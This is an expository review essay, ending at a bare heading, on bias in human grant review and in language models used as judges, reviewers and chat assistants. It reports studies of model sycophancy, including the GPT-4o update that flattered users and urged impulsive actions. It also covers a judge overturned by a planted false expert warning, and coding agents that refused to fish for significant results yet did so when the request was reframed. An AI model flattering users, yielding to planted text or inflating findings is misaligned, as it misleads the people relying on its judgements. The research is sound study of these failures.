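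Boudreau and colleagues concluded that experts notice things in a proposal that other reviewers miss, and that most of these are faults. For example, any medical researcher may see the merits of an idea, but only a specialist would know that the proposed measurement rarely works.

They also considered whether evaluators were trying to hold back competitors. If so, evaluators should have been especially hard on proposals that were both novel and close to their own work, or on the very closest ones. The researchers found neither pattern.

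Cognitive particularism could still be present, because closeness of topic doesn't measure agreement. Suppose that close evaluators score their allies' proposals one point too high and their opponents' three points too low. If allies and opponents are equally common, the average is one point too low, which is roughly what the experiment found. But the close evaluators' scores should then be more spread out, and Boudreau and colleagues found no significant difference in spread between close and distant evaluators. This is some evidence against such a split, but it is not conclusive, because their estimate was imprecise and distant evaluators' scores may have varied because they knew less about the subject.

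### Novel proposals

The same experiment gave a more worrying result for unusual ideas. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in a published medical paper. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs of keywords.

A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but more novelty lowered it, mostly among the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight-line estimate, which only roughly describes this relationship, puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel.

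Randomly assigning reviewers to proposals cannot rule out that the novel proposals were worse, because a proposal is equally novel whoever reads it. Boudreau and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing proposals with similar topics, lengths and numbers of references, from applicants with similar publication records. They had the necessary information only for applicants from the host university, which left 689 scores. They acknowledge that novelty may be inseparable from a lower chance of success.

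Evaluators' scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than usual. Even if such proposals are less likely to succeed, one would expect more disagreement about them, with some evaluators impressed by what could go right and others by what could go wrong. Boudreau and colleagues therefore ask whether evaluators can see the potential of a risky idea at all.

If evaluators do undervalue novel ideas, recruiting more of them will not correct this. Averaging many scores cancels out individual quirks but preserves any error the evaluators share. A reward model trained on their scores would also preserve the shared error.

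Keywords are only a rough guide to whether an idea conflicts with what evaluators believe. A proposal to show that a standard treatment is useless may have ordinary keywords even though it contradicts what every evaluator thinks, while one with an odd combination of keywords may contradict nobody. Other measures have similar limits. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), on education research funded by the US National Science Foundation, measures novelty by how far a proposal's wording departs from that of earlier funded proposals. By this measure, a proposal can be novel because it takes up a neglected subject or because it challenges a popular theory.

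### Reviewers who had cited the applicant

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that close reviewers had the opposite effect at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The paper separated two ways a reviewer's own field can influence a decision. Reviewers may know more about work in their own area, and they may also want it funded whatever its quality.

Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, an earlier draft of the same paper, sets this out as a model. A reviewer recommends an application when

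$$E(Q \mid s) > U - B$$

Here E(Q | s) is the quality the reviewer expects after reading the application, and U is the value of spending the money elsewhere. B is the private benefit the reviewer gets if the application is funded, and it is zero for applications outside the reviewer's area. Inside that area, B lowers the quality an application needs to get the reviewer's support, but the reviewer's expertise also makes the estimate of quality more accurate.

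These closely resemble response bias and discriminability in the syllogism experiments, and Li separated them in a similar way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong applications have a 30% chance of funding and weak ones a 10% chance when no reviewer works in their area. If a close reviewer raises these chances to 35% and 15%, the effect is pure favouritism. If the reviewer changes them to 35% and 5%, the only effect is that the committee gets better at telling strong applications from weak ones.

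Li used records of almost 100,000 applications and treated a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists are cited more, so to separate the effect of related reviewers from that of applicants' quality, she compared applicants whom the same number of committee members had cited, but who differed in how many of those members were "permanent". Permanent members of NIH committees serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones. According to the appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, the applicants she compared were of similar quality.

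In the draft, reviewers favoured their own area, and each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. They were also better at recognising good work in their area, as funding decisions followed the applications' later citations more closely when related reviewers were present. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding these reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. In the published paper, the benefits of expertise only "weakly" outweigh the harms of bias.

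One complication is that many NIH proposals have already been partly tested. Applicants for these large grants need so many preliminary results that they often apply with nearly finished research. This let Li estimate the quality of rejected applications by matching application titles with papers that the same scientists published too soon afterwards for the grant to have affected them. The reviewers therefore had some evidence to go on, unlike those who read six-page hypotheses at the medical school.

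Second, Li measured quality mostly by citations, which come from the same scientific community as the reviewers. If everyone in a field shares a mistaken belief, they may fund and cite the work that agrees with it, which would make the reviewers look like good judges.

### Why the two studies disagree

Boudreau and colleagues and Li agree that reviewers whose own work is close to a proposal are more discerning, but disagree on whether they are more generous. Boudreau and colleagues suggest this may be because the NIH reviewers in Li's study knew who the applicants were and discussed the applications as a committee, whereas the medical school's evaluators in their own study worked alone on anonymous proposals. The two studies may also have covered different ranges of closeness.

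Discussion alone probably doesn't explain the generosity. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes field experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored projects, saw other people's scores and could then change their own. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. Whether the other scores came from experts in a similar or a different field made no measurable difference. If committees behave like this, I would expect a specialist who notices a fault to lower the committee's score.

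It may matter more that NIH reviewers knew whose work they were judging and had more at stake, since a grant for a colleague's project brings money and attention to the reviewer's own area. Li also quotes an NIH reviewer, a specialist in neurotoxicology, who believed that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". A reviewer with this taste could favour one topic over all the others without any view about whether a particular hypothesis is true, and could do so just as easily if the proposals were anonymous.

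### Rivals who do not apply

Studies of reviewers' scores miss ideas that nobody submits. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this using 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They compared these scientists' research areas with similar areas whose leading scientists had not died.

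After the scientist's death, former collaborators published less in the area and other people published more. Azoulay and colleagues estimated in an earlier working paper that output from these other people rose by 8.6% on average. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and were not the dead scientist's established competitors. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

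Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that leading scientists had been using their influence over grants and journals to keep rivals out. Newcomers arrived mainly in areas that had lost an especially accomplished scientist, which suggests to them that the prospect of challenging a famous figure was enough to deter outsiders. Gatekeeping did seem to matter after the scientist's death, since fewer outsiders entered areas where the scientist's close collaborators were in a position to restrict access to funding or publication.

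A grant panel could therefore be fair to every proposal it receives and still see few that challenge the leading view, because potential challengers expect a bad reception and work on something else. However, Azoulay and colleagues measured what people worked on, not what they believed, so some of the newcomers may have fully agreed with the dead scientist and brought a new technique. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little evidence that older scientists are slower than younger ones to accept revolutionary ideas.

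### Researchers who stated their views first

Studying researchers' beliefs directly requires asking about them before the research starts. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) uses a project that did this, asking 158 researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The researchers then formed 71 teams, which estimated 1,253 statistical models on the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes.

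Borjas and Breznau reported that teams in favour of immigration tended to find that it increases public support for social welfare programs, and that teams against it tended to find the opposite. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were significantly negative, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'. The teams had made different choices about methods, such as whether to count immigrants already living in a country or those arriving each year, and five such choices accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the two sides.

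Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute this finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, arguing that it depends on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams. Borjas and Breznau had adjusted for each team's mix of academic disciplines. As the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains, a team whose mix no other team shares has no comparison, so it drops out of the estimate. With the four teams included, the link is no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is false and that they see no need to correct their conclusions.

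Borjas and Breznau found a significant link between teams' views on immigration and their findings in 88% of 883 versions of the analysis, though by a lenient standard (p < 0.10). Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant link in 81 of 84 versions, according to the blog post. Each pair decided which versions were reasonable, much as the original teams could. Before any adjustment, the average estimates hardly differed (0.014 for the pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for the anti-immigration ones), and only nine teams were anti-immigration. The link is best regarded as unproven.

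The peer ratings in this project are more relevant to proposals. Four or five other participants rated each team's design from a written description, without knowing the team's identity or results. Moderate teams received the highest ratings, averaging 0.35 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration ones.

Borjas and Breznau argue that the raters' own opinions cannot have affected these averages, because the organisers assigned designs to raters at random and hid the teams' identities. Their argument holds only if the raters' opinions balanced out, and they did not, since 31 teams were pro-immigration and nine were against. But if raters had favoured designs that suited their own side, the pro-immigration teams should have been rated highly, and they got the lowest ratings. Raters may not have been able to tell which answer a design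 would favour.

A preference for conventional methods would fit the ratings better. Every team had begun by reproducing an earlier study that found no effect. Borjas and Breznau suggest that conventional designs, which tended to confirm that finding, received the highest ratings. They add that an unconventional design might still have come closer to the truth.

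## Language models as judges of arguments and papers

Language models now do part of the judging that referees and grant panels used to do alone. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting machine-written text, flagged 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, as AI-generated. Developers also use models as judges when they train other models. The psychologists' experiments are easy to repeat on models because a model can answer thousands of questions, and it remembers none of the earlier ones if each question starts a new conversation.

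### What a prior belief can be in a model

Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs as people do, so experimenters work with things they can observe. They can ask a model whether some dogs are cats, without giving it any argument, and treat the answer as a belief acquired in training. They can put a belief into the prompt, such as the user's opinion or an earlier assessor's verdict. Or they can read the opinion a model gives at the start of its answer, before it has reasoned at any length. Experimenters can delete a belief from the prompt, but a belief from training affects every judgement the model makes on the subject.

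In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) studied how beliefs stated in a prompt affect models' answers. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, statements such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified". Some prompts then asked whether abortion was totally justified and others whether it was totally unjustified. A model that ignored the user's opinion would agree with it about half the time, because for every opinion, another prompt stated the opposite. Other prompts told the model outright to support or challenge the user's view. The models changed their answers to fit the prompt's framing, even on factual topics such as physics and mathematics.

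These results concern the user's beliefs. To test whether a model's own beliefs distort its judgement, experimenters have to keep the user's opinion out of the prompt.

### Syllogisms

Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that large language models, like people, are influenced by content when they judge syllogisms. Models have since become much better at this task. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2026), and six judged more than 95% of the syllogisms correctly.

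The study measured belief bias as how much more accurate a model was when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. They agree when a valid argument has a believable conclusion or an invalid one has an unbelievable conclusion, and conflict otherwise. Twelve of the 14 models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed, and the other two were more accurate when they conflicted. The average gap across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. It was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, but only 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B.

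This measure can show belief bias where there is none, a problem much like the one that misled psychologists for decades. Half of the syllogisms use nonsense words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted all of those syllogisms' conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments in which logic and belief agree are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in which they conflict. A model that called every argument invalid would score 78% on the first set and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points, even if it had no beliefs.

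The study's figures for each model make it possible to estimate how large the gap would be if the model accepted the same shares of valid and invalid arguments but ignored believability:

| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Reported gap | Gap if the model ignored belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 2% | 46.9 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 9% | 31.6 | 23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 0% | 28.0 | 30 |
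| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92% | 0% | 7.9 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 0% | 1.4 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% | −13.7 | −25 |

The largest gap is therefore mostly due to a general tendency not to answer "valid". Gemma accepts so many arguments that its response bias alone would have made its gap even more negative, so its negative gap hides a belief bias. Across all 14 models, response bias accounts for about 7 of the 10.8 points. The remaining 4 or so probably understate the effect of belief, because models have no prior beliefs about made-up things such as "blargs".

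The organisers of the SemEval 2026 Task 11 competition avoided this problem by using 960 syllogisms balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains that they divided each system's accuracy by a penalty that grew the more believability influenced its answers.

A model that does well on syllogisms may still do badly on looser kinds of reasoning. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence counts against it, for example when a general rule turns out to have an exception. Confirmation bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. On one type of reasoning, the bias measure was 0.94 for GPT-5.1 but 0.008 for Qwen3-32B when it reasoned at length before answering. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of mid-2026, so they can't show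 whether those models have the same weakness.

### How models represent validity and plausibility

Language models may confuse validity with believability because their internal representations of the two are similar. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested this on ten openly available models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The test used 1,280 syllogisms, half with true conclusions ("some dogs are canines") and half with false ones ("some dogs are cats").

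When Qwen2.5-32B answered without reasoning first, it accepted these shares:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid | 33% | 2% |

The model tells valid from invalid arguments much better than the participants in the 1983 experiment did, but it accepts both kinds more often when the conclusion is true. Bertolazzi and colleagues summarise this as a "content effect", which is 0 if believability makes no difference and 1 if believability determines every answer. The model's content effect was 0.35. Unlike the measure used by Poddar and colleagues, the content effect is 0 for a model that calls every argument invalid.

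A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the state just before the model answered. They averaged the states for the arguments it called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The difference is a direction from "invalid" to "valid". They found a direction from "false" to "true" in the same way, by asking the model about single statements.

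The two directions were similar, scoring between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models examined most closely, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. To check whether this was only because both tasks ask for a kind of "yes" or "no", the researchers found directions for two other yes-or-no questions, including whether a request was harmless. Those directions' similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

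Bertolazzi and colleagues then added or subtracted the direction for truth while the model judged whether an argument was valid, always pushing against the answer the model would have given. At some of the later layers, this reversed many of its answers. This shows that the representation of truth can change judgements of validity, which similarity alone did not establish. Pushing along the validity direction also changed the model's answers about whether statements were true.

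They also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the model's average state when judging truth from its average state when judging validity, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result to its state while it judged syllogisms. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07, and accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. These results are from the layer where the intervention worked best, so they may somewhat overstate the improvement.

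Letting the model reason step by step also reduced the content effect, to 0.10 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.21 to 0.01 for Qwen3-14B. But the two directions remained about as similar as before, so their similarity cannot fully explain the effect. Step-by-step reasoning does not always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often write a seemingly logical argument for the answer that believability suggests. Poddar and colleagues found little benefit from telling models to think step by step, perhaps because the same prompt told them to reply with a single word.

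### Whether a model's first opinion predicts where it ends up

Logic can show whether a syllogism is valid, but usually nobody knows the right probability for an open question. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to detect biased reasoning without knowing the answer.

Their method relies on the property of Bayesian reasoning that Dorst used against predictable polarisation. Someone who expected to end up more confident on average would already have a reason to be more confident now. So, over many questions, a rational reasoner's first opinion should not predict which way it will change.

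The Martingale Score measures how far it does. A second model reads the reasoning and rates the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then fit a straight line through the changes in belief:

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = M \cdot b_{\text{before}} + c$$

The score M is the slope, and c is a constant. With M = 0, the starting belief doesn't predict the change. With M = 0.1, an answer that starts at 0.9 gains 0.08 more per step than one that starts at 0.1, so the gap between them widens.

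He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question. Some asked for forecasts of real events. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, an internet forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. In the paper review task, the model acted as the official who decides whether a conference accepts a paper, based on its abstract, the reviews and the replies to them. When the models reasoned step by step, the average scores were:

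| Kind of question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 |
| Paper review | 0.086 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 |

Scores were positive for 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and kind of question. Telling the models to think critically hardly helped, lowering the average score across all the tests from 0.075 with no special prompt to 0.072. Having two copies of a model debate removed any significant effect from forecasts, but in paper review all 18 debate scores were positive, 11 of them significantly.

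In forecasting, higher scores were associated with less accurate predictions. He et al. could not show this for paper review, possibly because acceptance decisions are an unreliable measure of a paper's quality. It is therefore unclear how much this pattern harms models' reviews of papers.

Random errors in rating the first belief cannot explain the positive scores. If the second model rates an opening too high by accident, the next rating will tend to be lower, which pushes the score down. However, a model may open cautiously and state the same view more firmly at the end, which would produce a positive score even if it had weighed all the evidence fairly. The models also had all the evidence in the prompt from the start, so the experiment shows how their opinions develop as they write, but not how they respond to a new study.

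### Testing their own hypotheses

Confirmation bias can also influence which evidence a model looks for. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on a version of the number puzzle in which people must find the rule behind 2, 4, 6. Each game started with three numbers that fitted four plausible rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, include both signs, and include a multiple of 3. The model guessed the rule, proposed three more numbers, learned whether they fitted the hidden rule, and guessed again, for up to 45 rounds.

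The researchers compared how often a model proposed numbers its current guess ruled out with how often it proposed numbers the guess allowed. All eleven models proposed allowed numbers more often. The ratio of ruled-out to allowed numbers was 0.66 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found the rule in 73% of games, and 0.14 for Qwen3-32B in its "thinking" mode, which found it in 41%. In Wason's original experiment with people, the ratio was 1.79 among those whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 among the others.

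Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in Opposites" tells the model to take some property of the last three numbers and propose numbers with the opposite property. "Dual-Goal" asks for two rules, DAX and MED, where MED covers everything DAX does not. The feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so a test that fails one rule gives information about the other.

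With these instructions, the average discovery rate rose from 42% to 56% among the six models that produced long reasoning before answering. The other five averaged 19% without the instructions, 25% with Think in Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal. Without the instructions, all eleven models averaged about 32%.

Testing numbers that fit one's guess can prove the guess wrong if the real rule is narrower than the guess, because some of those numbers can get a "no". Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, for which such tests are less useful. Confirmation bias explains only part of the differences between models. Switching on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode raised its discovery rate from 33% to 41%, even though the model then tried far fewer numbers that its guess ruled out.

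Training can make some of the improvement permanent. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers to the Think in Opposites prompt, it was also better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of the problems from a difficult competition, compared with 33% before the training. The gain for the larger Qwen3-32B was small and not statistically significant.

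### Reviewing papers with altered claims

Mahoney's experiment would be easy to repeat with a model as the referee. Experimenters could ask the model how probable a claim is, then have it review two versions of a paper, with the same methods and opposite results, in separate conversations. Mahoney had to compare different people, but here the same model could review both versions. Several experiments use a similar design but vary something other than the direction of the result.

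In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), researchers gave model reviewers an original paper and a copy whose reasoning they had deliberately broken, in one case by changing a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. A good reviewer should rate the broken copy lower and comment more on its soundness, but these reviewers failed to notice the faults. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025), researchers altered a paper's contribution, soundness or presentation, and the model's overall rating moved by less than 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The reviewers in both studies had poor discriminability. When a rating depends so little on the quality of the work, other influences can affect it more.

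The wording of a paper's claims can influence how a language model judges it. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) found that adding unsupported positive sentences to abstracts and conclusions raised the scores. In one example, the model also gave essentially the same answers about a paper whether it had the full text or only the title and abstract. A reviewer that relies on the abstract mostly sees the authors' own account of their findings.

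More recently, *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared versions of papers with the same content but different wording. Model reviewers clearly preferred confident wording, and the preference was often strong enough to change a recommendation between "reject" and "accept". This resembles the orthopaedic reviewers' preference for positive results, but is easier to call a mistake because confident wording adds no evidence, whereas a clear difference between two treatments may be more useful to a surgeon than no difference.

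Planting a belief in the prompt can also change a verdict. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two model judges had to decide whether another AI system had moved a database correctly. Both inspected the result and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also read a false warning, supposedly from an expert who had screened the work. That judge failed the system with a score of 0.70, while the other gave 0.99. Checking the facts did not help because the judge gave the warning more weight than what it had found.

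### Why training on published text may favour received views

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which makes them more likely to repeat claims that appear often in it. Much of what they learn about science comes from published papers, which leave out most failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argues that models trained on this literature may not have learned what flawed or unsuccessful work usually looks like, and may therefore praise it. The paper proposes testing this hypothesis by having models review papers with and without a collection of failed studies in the prompt.

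Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest a similar cause for belief bias. Most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so a model could learn to treat truth as a sign of validity. This would work for nearly all the text it is trained on but fail on a syllogism with a false premise, such as one that assumes dogs are cats. The researchers did not examine the training text, so this too is a conjecture.

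If these explanations are right, a model reviewer would tend to favour work that resembles what already exists. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers scored papers written by models higher than papers written by people, and repeatedly undervalued some human-written papers that experts thought valuable. This could reflect a preference for familiar text, but it could equally reflect a preference for a particular writing style.

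Favouring established views is often reasonable when judging an untested hypothesis, since most of those views rest on good evidence. But how often a claim appears in published text also reflects fashion and journals' preference for positive results. Asking the same model for ten reviews would not remove the resulting error, just as enlarging a grant panel does not remove the errors its members share. Reviews from other models would help only to the extent that their errors differ, and models trained on much the same literature may share many errors.

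## Chat assistants that learned from ratings to agree with users

A language model can learn from published text to favor familiar claims before anyone has rated its answers. Ratings also influence models, and researchers have studied this effect most closely in chat assistants that agree with their users. They are still working out how much of this sycophancy comes from the raters.

### What raters rewarded in 2023

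Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The researchers asked the assistants to comment on an argument, adding either "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The assistants were more positive when the user said they liked the argument. When a user challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

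These models are long out of date, but the researchers also examined the ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a set that Anthropic had used for training, in which a person had picked the more helpful answer of each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the person's choice from these features:

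$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight α<sub>i</sub> is how much raters care about the feature, and σ turns the total into a probability. The formula predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

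No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that raised this chance the most, though it was not always first. Truthfulness and many other features also raised it.

Sharma and colleagues then tested how optimising answers for the reward model behind Claude 2 affects sycophancy. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made two of three kinds of sycophancy rarer. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model made two kinds more common. But the assistant was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the ratings cannot have been the only cause.

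In a further experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and raters chose between an answer that convincingly agreed and one that explained the mistake. The raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest ones, the reward model scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Raters can thus reward a false claim simply because they can't tell that it is false. People who rate research ideas often can't tell whether a claim is false either.

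### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. By 27 April the company had seen that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

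OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

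This is a developer's early assessment of its own mistake. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It does show how sycophancy can get past a developer's checks. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because the users liked it.

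Users' approval had therefore helped both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. If users reward agreement, testing whether they like the result will not reveal the problem. Developers would miss the same problem if they trained an idea generator on some researchers' ratings and then asked those researchers whether its ideas had improved.

### Newer tests of the explanation

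Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or the matter is open. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made this distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which examined three sets of human preferences. A language model judged whether each claim by a user was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In a check on 299 examples, the model's judgements matched those of the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

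| Source of the preferences | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd-workers, Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims they were 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say that raters generally like agreement. They add that a model might still learn to agree with claims in general from good ratings, if raters reward agreement with many valid claims.

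Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested language models that rate answers by written criteria. They searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make these models favour sycophantic answers, and trained a small model on criteria that either stressed or played down each value. Stressing these values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points, whereas values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models.

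In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 openly available models through training, using 741 saved versions. In one test, a user confesses to putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a nut allergy. They write the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then have the user state an opinion, ask "Are you sure?" or make a neutral remark. They measure how much more often the assistant abandons its verdict under pressure than after the neutral remark.

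Most of the models already yielded to opposing opinions before developers trained them on preferences. At the end of the first stage of training on general text, OLMo-3 7B was 24 points more likely to change its verdict when given an opposing opinion. This effect grew to 59 points within 2,000 training steps once the developers added text containing instructions. Later training raised or lowered the effect, typically by about 11 points.

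But the later stages largely determined which questions a model yielded on, and models that developers had trained differently from the same starting point yielded on different questions. Ratings can therefore strengthen, weaken or redirect a model's tendency to agree even when they did not create it.

### Researchers as users

Few of these experiments involve research, but some newer ones come close. Batista and Griffiths (2026) open *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with their own example. When they told Gemini 3 Pro that they would like to write a paper about sycophantic AI and belief formation, it called this "a strong, timely, and high-impact research topic".

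They then had 557 people play a version of the number puzzle with GPT-5.1. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone saw 2, 4, 6, stated a guess and rated their confidence in it, and then received two more sequences from the chatbot, with a chance to revise after each. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions about which sequences to show:

| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
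|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever it chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no special instructions, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. Every sequence the confirming chatbot showed people fitted the hidden rule as well as their guess, so it misled them through its choice of examples, not by lying. In the earlier number puzzle, players chose one-sided tests themselves, but here the chatbot chose the one-sided examples for them.

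A careful reasoner can be misled this way too. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers going up by two" and thinks one in ten random sequences of even numbers would fit that guess. If they believe the chatbot picks examples at random, each fitting sequence is ten times as probable under their guess as under "any even numbers", and two such sequences raise their confidence from 50% to 99%. If they knew the chatbot always picks sequences to fit the guess, each sequence would be equally probable under both rules, and they would stay at 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version, in which such users become more certain of whatever they guessed first but on average get no closer to the truth.

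The experiment does not show why GPT-5.1 behaves this way. Batista and Griffiths suggest training on ratings as one possible cause, but the model may also have treated a stated guess as a request to check it.

*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) gave a model summaries of a user's study and asked it to report what the results showed. Each summary described a real effect, a false effect caused by another variable, a clear absence of any effect, or a study too small to tell. Each request was neutral, asked for honesty, demanded brutal criticism, or asked for every possible sign of a meaningful finding. The model wrote 30 reports for each combination of summary type and request type, 480 in total.

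The user who hoped for a meaningful finding rarely got a false one. A model acting as judge found only 5 of the 480 reports more positive than the results justified. When the study was too small to show whether there was an effect, all 30 reports for the hopeful user were wrong, but mostly because they said there was none. The demand for brutal criticism did more damage, leading the model to cast unwarranted doubt on the real effect in 29 of 30 reports, although it had reported that effect correctly every time after a neutral request.

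These requests explicitly told the model which way to search, so the errors may come from following instructions too far rather than from a tendency to please the user. Balani and Panda also describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues (2026) in which two coding agents analysed data from four published studies that had found little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results on the grounds that this would be misconduct. But when the request presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty, they tried one analysis after another and produced inflated estimates.

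### How selection enlarges a modest bias

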